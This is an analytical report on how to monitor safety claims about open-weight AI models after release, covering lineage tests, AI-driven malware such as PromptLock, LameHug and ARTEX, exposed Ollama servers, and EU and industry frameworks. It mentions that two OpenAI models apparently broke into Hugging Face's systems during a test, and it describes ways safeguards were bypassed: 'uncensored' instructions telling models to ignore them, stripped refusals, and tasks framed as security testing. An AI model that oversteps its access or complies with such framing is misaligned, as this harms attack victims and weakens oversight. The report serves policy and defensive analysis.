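
### Which models to test

People monitoring an inability claim can use lineage to determine which models belong in M, the set of modifications the claim covers. If a model with no stated parent proves good at designing pathogens, a match with gpt-oss would make that finding evidence against OpenAI's claim. A false match would discredit a claim that may be true, so a link from an output test with 90% precision justifies further investigation but not announcing a refutation.

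How much lineage tests raise v, the chance that a failure becomes public and people connect it with the right model, depends on how often failures become public. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone makes the dangerous derivative, a 75% chance that its ability then becomes known, and an 80% chance that someone then identifies the parent. Then v is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3. Perfect lineage tests would raise the last figure to 100% and v to 0.375. For a claim that had a 20% chance of being false at release, a period with no reported failure would then lower that chance to 13.5% instead of 14.9%. The gain is small because lineage tests don't make secret derivatives public.

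Lineage tests don't measure what a derivative can do. Cursor also built the later Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and Composer 2.5 outperforms Composer 2 at programming. A perfect lineage test would identify both as descendants of K2.5. To learn how far someone had extended K2.5's abilities, a tester would have to run each derivative on the dangerous task.

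Cursor's results suggest that testing the original model more thoroughly can't replace testing its derivatives. During Composer 2's training, the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts rose along with the average score, which suggests that the model had learned to solve problems that were previously out of its reach. Some researchers argue instead that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If they are right, a tester could estimate a derivative's abilities by giving the original many attempts at each problem. Cursor's results come from programming tasks and may not hold for hacking or biology. Outsiders could test Composer 2 only through Cursor's service, for as long as Cursor let them.

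## PromptLock and exposed Ollama servers: traces of models in use

A derivative that its maker keeps private won't appear in a search of Hugging Face, but running it may still leave traces. Malware can contain a model's name, a badly configured server can answer requests from strangers, and investigators sometimes obtain an attacker's computer. A trace's usefulness for checking an inability claim depends on whether it identifies the model, whether it shows an ability that the developer had denied, and how long after the event it becomes available.

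### The ransomware that came from a university

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. On 25 August 2025, according to Notebookcheck, a sample was found on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It contained written instructions for an AI model to generate the attack code again each time the program ran. ESET (2025), the Slovak security company that found the sample, named it PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released 20 days before the sample was found. PromptLock accessed the model through Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer.

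The model was easy to identify because its name was in the code, but nothing as obvious showed who had written the program. iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* reported that ESET had seen no attacks with PromptLock and suspected from the start that it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. But anyone who read only the headline of ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* could easily have concluded that criminals had started using OpenAI's new model within weeks. On 3 September ESET added that academic researchers had been in touch and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* states outright that the sample came from the academic study.

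Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) of New York University describe the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0*. They asked whether a language model could run a whole ransomware attack without a human, and what signs of it defenders could look for. They tested only open models, partly because commercial providers block such requests and may suspend the account, which gives criminals the same reason to avoid them.

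The early coverage could also mislead people about gpt-oss's abilities. OpenAI had claimed that the larger gpt-oss model fell short of its High level for hacking even after malicious fine-tuning. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already inside the victim's computer, so their model did not have to break in, the kind of skill OpenAI's hacking tests measured. They gave the model small tasks that looked legitimate, without special tricks to get past refusals, and it refused only a few. PromptLock is therefore evidence that an open model will write routine code for a harmful purpose, which OpenAI had not denied.

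Even the model name in the code doesn't establish which weights were used, because a program requests a model from Ollama by name, and whoever runs Ollama decides which file has that name. If an attacker had fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on hacking data and stored it under the original name, the malware sample would look the same. Notebookcheck also points out that if the model runs on the same machine as the malware, there is no traffic to an outside AI service to track.

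### LameHug and the company in the middle

On 10 July 2025, a month before PromptLock, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified malware that used an open model against real targets. The malware, LameHug, was attached to emails sent to government bodies that claimed to come from a ministry. It sent written descriptions of tasks to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and received commands in return. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28 with "a moderate level of confidence". APT28 is a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*.

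LameHug's makers called Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face could see the requests, connect them to an account and cut that account off. Alibaba, which made Qwen, could not see the requests. The New York researchers, who meant no harm, avoided using a service that could monitor them. Whether a company holds useful records of an open model's use thus depends on where the attacker chooses to run it.

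CERT-UA named the malware in an update on 17 July, a week after identifying the emails. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, dates from 21 April 2026, nine months after the campaign. The AI Incident Database lists the Qwen model and the server that received the stolen files as "alleged" implicated systems, and gives Hugging Face and Alibaba as the alleged developers. Writing short system commands is ordinary work for a programming model, and the case does not show that Qwen could do anything unexpected. Anyone who ranked developers by their number of entries would still count this one against Alibaba.

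### Servers that strangers can reach

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and many people do this without adding a password. For *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for Ollama servers reachable from outside. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries and recorded which models and functions each one listed.

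Far fewer servers were online at any one time. The researchers made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. The 13% of hosts observed more than 100 times account for 76% of these observations, or about 240 each. That is close to one per host per day, so perhaps 25,000 servers were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the number of hosts reported. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once, and some of these may be home computers already counted under another internet address.

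A server that responds to a scanner may also be of little use to a stranger. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes an earlier scan that found 10,600 exposed servers, of which only 1,500 answered at least one of two harmless questions.

| What the scanners recorded | Result in *Silent Brothers* |
|---|---|
| Most common model families | Llama, then Qwen2, then Gemma2 |
| Most common size | 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26% of hosts |
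| Most common compression | 4-bit, 72% of the formats observed |
| Models able to call outside tools | On over 48% of hosts |
| Standard "uncensored" instructions | On at least 201 hosts |

The order of the three families stayed the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. The scan is better evidence of what people run than a download count, because each model it found was on a working server. But it mostly covers models that fit on an ordinary graphics card. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, would take up about 377 gigabytes even with 4-bit compression. Such a scan is therefore least likely to find the models for which claims about what they cannot do are most in doubt.

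The 201 "uncensored" hosts make up only 0.1% of the total. Their owners had added written instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls the number a lower bound because it could read these instructions only where servers exposed them. The count would also miss models whose refusals had already been removed, since they need no such instructions. Family labels don't show fine-tuning either, so a Llama model fine-tuned on hacking data would still be listed as Llama.

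Scanners cannot find servers behind a firewall or on a private network, and this scan covered only Ollama, one of several programs for running models. Nobody has a good estimate of the proportion of Ollama servers that are exposed. 25,000 visible servers would imply 250,000 in all if one in ten were exposed, or 25 million if one in a thousand were. Exposing a server is often a mistake, which a competent attacker is less likely to make than a hobbyist.

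The owner of an exposed server may also have nothing to do with how others use it, since anyone who finds the server can send it prompts while the owner pays for the electricity. An investigator could trace spam written this way to a family's computer and get no further. Even finding the owner is often difficult. SentinelLABS could not determine what type of network 19% of the hosts were on.

Decoy servers can fill a small part of this gap, because their operators can record the requests that strangers send. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) describes decoys set up by the security company GreyNoise that logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of the visitors seemed to be mapping AI systems for later attacks. The sessions show that people are looking for exposed models, but not what those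 people would do with them. The number of exposed AI tools of all kinds also grew by more than 60% in nine months, according to Underhill's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026).

### What a routing service can count

The operators of routing services such as OpenRouter can count the tokens each hosted model processes, so their rankings measure use more directly than downloads do. The rankings also appear quickly. But they cover only the service's own customers, who are not typical.

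Let tᵢ be all the tokens that people process with model i in a week, and rᵢ the fraction that passes through the router. The model's share in the router's ranking is then:

shareᵢ = tᵢrᵢ / Σ tⱼrⱼ

Suppose people process 100 billion tokens a week with a small model, mostly on their own computers, and 1% of that passes through the router. They process another 20 billion with a very large model that few can run at home, and 30% of that passes through. The router counts 1 billion tokens for the small model and 6 billion for the large one, so the large model looks six times as popular even though people use the small one five times as much. These numbers are illustrative, but router counts probably often understate the use of small models relative to large ones, since people have less reason to pay for access to a model they can run themselves.

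Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. One software agent retrying failures on a long task can use as many tokens as many people asking short questions, so a rise in tokens after a new agent program comes out may reflect a few heavy users. The rankings don't show whether any of them did something the developer thought impossible.

These figures exclude private use. An attacker running a modified model on rented machines has no reason to send requests through a router, and would lose privacy by doing so. Routing data are most useful for choosing which models to test, because a model that suddenly becomes popular for long agent tasks is worth examining more closely.

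### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They paired it with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC named six of the testing tools but none of the models.

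The most prominent tool was ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, describes attacks on many industries since at least August. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its user connects it to either a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open one such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

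The FBI went further than the NCSC in identifying the models. Its alert draws on an analysis of attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, where DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most used. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of ability and low price, and to a lack of noticeable safeguards when the user presents the task as security testing.

That is useful evidence, but it concerns a family of models, and attackers who let investigators examine their installations may differ from those who don't. Attackers can also use an open-weight model without running the weights themselves. ARTEX connects to outside model providers, and a low price is a reason to buy access to a model as well as to rent machines to run it. If attackers bought access to DeepSeek, some company had records of their requests and could have closed their accounts. But those records may lead to the wrong person,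 because access keys can be stolen. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups that stole customers' access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

Scans for ARTEX, like scans for Ollama, miss installations behind firewalls. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports 1,465 hosts with exposed installations, while the FBI reports over 1,600 exposed consoles and expects the true total to be much higher because of firewalls. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists signs that victims can use to recognise ARTEX in network traffic. These signs identify the tool regardless of which model is connected to it, and attackers can fake some of them.

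Whether these attacks show an ability that a developer had denied depends on how the developer worded the denial. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. By that account, the attacks don't contradict a claim that a model cannot find and exploit new weaknesses in well-defended systems. But the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex operations, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours. This would be evidence against a claim like the one in Goemans and colleagues' template, that a non-expert with the model remains less capable than a cybersecurity apprentice. An investigator would still have to separate the model's contribution from the tool's. DeepSeek is not known to have made such a claim about its Flash models.

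The reports also came late. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. The statements don't quite contradict each other, since the earlier ones compared attacks with the number of flaws. But anyone reassured in early November by the lack of a visible rise was relying on information up to two months out of date.

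A rise in AI-assisted attacks had probably begun by 6 October, which weakens Lambert's argument of that date about the lack of serious attacks with GLM-5.3. The rise doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused any of the attacks, and ARTEX's ability to work with GLM models is not evidence that a particular attacker used one.

### From an incident to a model

Investigators can identify the model behind an attack from its name in malware or a tool's settings, as with PromptLock and ARTEX, from a hosting company's records of the attacker's requests, or from the attacker's own machine. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. These logs show what the attackers asked for and which product they used, but the analysis covers cloud services such as Claude Code and Gemini. Identifying a model from its writing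 alone usually takes far more text than a victim has, or help from a developer that kept the model's training records.

Without any of these traces, investigators have little evidence of which model an attacker used. Speed or persistence suggests that an attack was automated but doesn't identify the model. Timing doesn't identify it either. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks had disruptions within days of the FBI's November alert, but that no evidence linked them to ARTEX. Nobody publishes a figure for how often investigators fail to identify the model, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because many victims never learn that the attacker used AI.

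Terrorism cases can take even longer to surface. Arrests and prosecutions that mention AI usually concern conduct from months or years earlier, and plots that never lead to a charge may remain unknown. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones or show whether the attackers needed the help. Even when a chatbot is named, its name may not reveal which model it used at the time.

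| Trace | Does it identify the model? | Does it show a denied ability? | How late is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | By name, but not whether someone altered it | No | 20 days after the model's release, and nine more for the sample's origin |
| LameHug | By name | No | A week after CERT-UA identified the emails |
| Ollama scan | By family, size and format | No | Up to ten months or more |
| Routing figures | By name | No | Usually days |
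| NCSC report | No | No | Up to 12 weeks |
| FBI alert on ARTEX | By family | Only if the developer had denied helping novices | About three months |
| Terrorism tracker | Sometimes only the product | Not from the totals | Months or years |

One can also estimate how far a trace should change someone's mind. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(trace | claim false) / P(trace | claim true)

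If a claim that a model lacks some hacking ability has a 20% chance of being false, the odds that it is false are 0.25. Seeing attackers use the model for routine break-ins might have a 90% chance if the claim is false and an 80% chance if it is true. That evidence would raise the odds to 0.28 and the probability to 22%. Investigators might instead report that the model, working alone, found and exploited an unknown flaw in a well-defended system. If the chance of such a report is 20% when the claim is false and 1% when it is true, the report would raise the odds from 0.25 to 5 and the probability to 83%.

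The 1% is the chance that the report is mistaken, for example because investigators blamed the wrong model or missed a human expert's help. If that chance were 10%, the same report would raise the probability to only 33%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why careful attribution can matter more than the number of incidents. A hundred routine break-ins using DeepSeek models are mostly evidence that the models are cheap and convenient.

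For a model that an attacker runs privately, the most informative trace would be the weights. If investigators seized a machine that still held them, testers could compare them with known base models and test the model on the dangerous task. They could then find out whether the attacker had used the model as released or had trained it to do more. But investigators would usually obtain the weights only after an attack had succeeded and they had found the machine behind it.

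## The EU code and the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework: who must watch and what they can still do

Most of the evidence about what people do with an open model comes from police, security companies and academic testers, none of whom has a duty to check the developer's safety claims. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, assigns some of that work to developers. So does the framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026.

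In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which also proposed monitoring. It advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government collect evidence of risks, judge it against thresholds and stay ready to restrict models later. The two newer documents give the monitoring mainly to the developer, which knows the model best but also has the most to lose from unfavorable findings.

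### What the EU code asks a developer to watch

The chapter covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. A company that signs must monitor such a model after release and check whether its risks are still acceptable. The code gives eleven example methods, and signatories must consider them but don't have to use them all. Several suit open weights, such as paying people who report flaws, supporting outside research, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. A developer watching those sources could have found PromptLock and thousands of uncensored variants. Other methods, such as logging the model's inputs and outputs, are only possible for whoever hosts the model.

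Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights meets the first requirement. If the developer also has an internal version that never refuses, it could give testers private access to it, so that they would not have to rely on a public variant that may have become less capable when someone removed its refusals.

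Before release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For an inability claim, these conditions would resemble the assumptions behind the gpt-oss claim, each of which can be turned into a field indicator.

The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples: one of the listed conditions has come true, further post-training has changed the model's abilities, testers have found better methods, or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident.

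For its most capable models, a developer must send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) are unchanged. This exception is awkward for open weights, because a developer can truthfully say that its files have not changed in six months even if other people's derivatives can now do far more. The code's definition of "model" includes fine-tuned versions and versions without safeguards, but leaves open whether versions made by strangers count. There is a good argument that they should, because signatories are meant to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

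Responsibility can also pass to whoever modifies a model. Tse and colleagues note that under the EU rules, a company becomes the provider of a model once it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule works for a company like Cursor, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to report to the EU.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

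| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are short for a host, which can search its records, but the developer of an open model may never learn that its model was involved. Suppose a signatory had made one of the models used with the hacking tool ARTEX and first heard about the attacks from the FBI's alert of 13 November 2026. Its five days would have started then, about three months after the attacks began. The code also calls for an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, which an open-weight developer usually cannot obtain. The developer may record in its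 report that this information is missing.

Under the code, post-market monitoring lasts until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A developer that deletes its download page could argue that its duty to monitor has ended, even though copies are still in use. Regulators could reply that the model is still available if other people host it. Under the developer's reading, if the code had applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway could have stopped monitoring the model on the day it removed it.

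The EU code ends the duty to protect a model's weights from theft once anyone can download them. It also exempts any closed model that is less capable than some open one, since a thief could download the better model instead. A strong open release can therefore reduce other companies' security duties.

### Who is bound in December 2026

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the law behind it. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means.

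Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed by the end of July. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the European Commission's list of signatories in April 2026. Some of the most important open-weight developers are therefore outside the code, though the law may still apply to them.

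Open models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Those with systemic risk are not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs to train gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, which gives:

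2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

Training usually runs well below a chip's top speed, so the real total was probably lower still. Unless other computing counts, such as generating training data, gpt-oss-120b falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but if it has not designated this one, OpenAI may have no duty under the code to monitor the open model with the most carefully tested inability claim. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. They expected it to cover hundreds within a few years, but had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

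The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE's *Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek-R1 but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cutoff.

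The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. An open letter to the European Council urged EU leaders to ensure that such requests are followed by evaluations and, if necessary, removals and fines. The letter also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July, and they could hardly search Hugging Face for dangerous derivatives alongside their other work.

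In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. OpenAI hosted those models itself, but when a model's weights are open, regulators will probably depend even more on what others choose to publish.

### Three indirect signals and three zones

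In place of direct monitoring, Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect signals, and concede that these "do not close the visibility gap".

One signal is abuse detected on comparable hosted models. If criminals start using a hosted model to write a new kind of malware, an open model of similar ability can probably do it too. This signal can arrive early because the host has logs. But a host sees only what people try on its own service, and people it bans may continue on open weights. Comparable models are also hard to identify. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, yet one scored more than twice as high as the other at writing exploits. For a developer like Z.ai, the closest comparison is its own hosted version of the open model, though the developer can learn little about derivatives from it.

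Another signal comes from technical checks of derivatives on public hubs. These could expose new abilities directly if someone tests the models for dangerous abilities rather than just counting uploads. Tse and colleagues mention methods for tracing lineage and a searchable map of public models, which would help testers choose which models to check. They do not set a schedule or a budget, or say who should do the testing.

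Finally, developers, hubs and security companies could share warnings and coordinate their response to incidents. This would help most when each has only part of the evidence. A security company may know the name of the model in a piece of malware, a hub may know which derivative matches it, and the developer may know how to test it. Sharing can help them respond even if they keep what they learn among themselves, but it would raise v, the chance that a failure of the claim becomes public, only if they publish it.

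The framework sorts models into three zones. Its limits come from a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which defines "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable outcomes.

| Zone | Decision before release | What remains after release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Monitor the model's effects through available feedback channels |
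| Yellow | Release in stages, to approved users or through a hosted service | Developers and hubs maintain the safeguards that make the risk tolerable |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release | If the model turns red after release, rely on other people's defences, because nobody can reverse the release |

A model can change zones even if its weights stay the same. Tse and colleagues judge risk by the model's surroundings, the people who might misuse it, the abilities they could get out of it, and society's capacity to withstand the harm. Cheaper fine-tuning can move a model towards red, and better defences can move it back towards green. Developers therefore have a reason to keep assessing a model they can no longer change.

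Tse and colleagues also want lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. If H is the highest acceptable score for a hosted model and g is the most that later modification is likely to add, the limit for an open model is:

open threshold = H − g

Suppose H is 50% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits. Z.ai reports that further training raised the score from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, so g would be 30 points and the open threshold 20%. GLM-5.2 would have failed because its score was above that threshold, but nobody outside Z.ai could have known in June that g was 30 points. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate what modification could add by attacking their own models before release, for example with malicious fine-tuning. Such tests measure only what present methods can add, and later methods may add more. The EU code requires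 a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that understate a model's ability, but it lets the developer choose the size.

A low threshold also has drawbacks, since it would have kept GLM-5.2 from defenders such as Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues think thresholds for open models might rise if the community gets better at finding threats.

They also advise developers to compare a new model with the most capable closed models, and to accept lighter checks if it is well below them. This saves effort, but a model can fall further behind while the danger from it stays the same or grows. GLM-5.3 will look weak in two years, but people will still be able to use it to attack unpatched software.

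The framework is voluntary, and one of its two publishers, Z.ai, sells and releases the kind of model it covers. The framework cites Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but does not give the model's zone, so outsiders cannot tell what change in the evidence would move it to red.

### What an alarm can still trigger

If a tester shows that a modified open model can do something its developer said it couldn't, several responses are still possible, but few affect the copies people already have.

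| Response | Who can do it | Effect on copies already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | The developer, testers, security agencies | Reduces harm if defenders have time to act |
| Fix exposed software | Software makers and their customers | Reduces harm, whichever model attackers use |
| Remove downloads | Hubs | None, though fewer people get new copies |
| Stop offering the model as a service | Hosting companies | Stops people who rent access, but not those who run the weights |
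| Withhold the next release | The developer | None, but denies attackers a stronger model |
| Correct the published claim | The developer | None directly, but lets others reassess their own decisions |

Warnings and fixes work because they protect the target. The NCSC found that attackers in autumn 2026 were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness, which defenders generally know how to fix, but fixing them takes time. If a fix takes 30 days, defenders warned on the day of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, 23 days after the weights were released, would have finished on day 53. Z.ai announced the model's abilities 11 days before releasing the weights, so defenders who started then would have finished on day 19. Attackers who needed six weeks from the release to prepare would have been too late in the second case but not in the first.

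There are fewer quick fixes for biological threats than for hacking. Companies that make DNA can screen orders more strictly, but a country cannot develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. A warning about a model's biological capabilities is therefore likely to prevent less harm than an equally early warning about hacking capabilities.

Asking hubs and hosting companies to act is still worthwhile. Hugging Face could have cut off the LameHug attackers because they used its hosted service. Removing a model from the main hubs also makes it harder for casual users to find. An order from the AI Office to withdraw a model from the EU market would have similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute says a developer can also replace a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that people drop the old one sooner. Companies would probably switch, but an attacker who wants the dangerous ability has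 no reason to.

Correcting the claim matters because other developers rely on such claims. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing open models. If one developer's inability claim turns out to be false, others that used its model as a harmless baseline may have to reconsider their own releases.

The weakness of these responses makes monitoring less valuable. Let p be the chance that the inability claim is false and v the chance that monitoring reveals this in time. Let m be the share of the harm that a response can then prevent. If a false claim leads to harm L when nobody responds, the expected harm is:

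p(1 − vm)L

If p is 0.2 and the operator of a hosted model can prevent all the harm by switching it off, so that m is 1, raising v from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the expected harm from 0.14L to 0.02L, or by 86%. For an open model with m at 0.25, the same improvement in monitoring cuts it from 0.185L to 0.155L, or by 16%. The inputs are invented, and a host's shutdown can also come too late. But the comparison suggests that a developer cannot make up for a weak pre-release test by promising to watch the model afterwards. It also suggests that spending money on faster patching may do more good than spending it on monitoring alone, since patching raises m.

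### A safety case for a system nobody can change

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep a safety argument up to date. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers have to revise their safety arguments as they learn how the cars behave on the road. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the argument and set a limit for each. When an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument or change the system. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on the cyber safety case of Goemans and colleagues.

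A developer could do much of this for an open model. If a derivative of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned version on laboratory troubleshooting, the software would flag the assumption that OpenAI's training had brought out nearly all of the weights' capabilities, then the inability claim that depends on that assumption. OpenAI could repeat its tests and publish a new conclusion.

Once a model's weights are released, the usual method no longer works, because a safety case is supposed to justify running a system and the developer no longer decides whether the model runs. A carmaker that finds a fault can update the software or take the cars off the road. The developer of an open model can correct the safety case without making anybody safer.

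The method makes more sense if the "system" includes society's defences as well as the weights. A safety case could claim, for example, that the makers of the most widely used browsers can patch a newly found flaw within two weeks. If patching slowed down, the indicator would pass its limit, and browser makers could act. But the developer would be relying on work it doesn't control, so the claim would be credible only if the people responsible for the defences had agreed to it.

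A dynamic safety case could also give developers a reason not to monitor their models. Under the EU code, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think the justification has failed, and a company that does little monitoring will seldom have such grounds. To reduce this problem, the code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it requires access for outside evaluators. Neither measure removes the commercial cost of announcing that a model already on thousands of computers is more dangerous than the company had said.

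### Whether an inability claim should expire

A developer could avoid some of this by giving the claim an end date. For example, it might state that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, given specified limits on money, data and skill, and that this claim expires on 30 June unless the developer renews it after new tests.

The best argument for an expiry date is that an inability claim gets weaker even when nothing visibly goes wrong, because the set of possible modifications keeps growing. Without a date, a claim from 2025 can still be quoted in 2027 as if someone had just tested it. An expiry date makes the claim lapse unless somebody repeats the tests, so the developer no longer benefits when nobody reports new results.

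The date can follow from how fast the claim is likely to weaken. Suppose a developer is confident to degree C₀ at release, wants confidence of at least C, and expects new methods to defeat a true claim at a constant rate h per year. The claim should expire after:

T = ln(C₀ / C) / h

With C₀ at 90%, C at 80% and h at 0.2, T is about seven months. If h is 0.6, T falls to about ten weeks, roughly the time between Z.ai's releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The code's six-month interval would then be too long. An expiry date therefore needs to be accompanied by conditions that end the claim early, such as the release of a much stronger model on the same base.

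The best argument against putting an expiry date on a safety claim is that people can still use the weights after the date passes. A developer's willingness to vouch for a model for only six months is a poor reason to publish weights that people can use for decades. A date might even make an unsafe release look careful. When a claim lapses, readers may not know whether the model failed a test or nobody paid for one. Repeating OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could cost millions of dollars, which a small developer or a university might not have. Some developers will have gone out of business or lost interest by the expiry date.

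This objection convincingly limits what a dated claim can justify. Before publishing weights, a developer should also explain what will protect people once the claim no longer holds, for example that software makers will have fixed the flaws the model could help to exploit. A developer that can't explain this has a reason to keep the model hosted for longer. The objection is weaker against dating the claim, because leaving out the date wouldn't make the claim last longer. The practical problems are also manageable, since a developer could mark a lapsed claim as "not retested" instead of "false" and set aside money at release for an outside group to repeat the tests.
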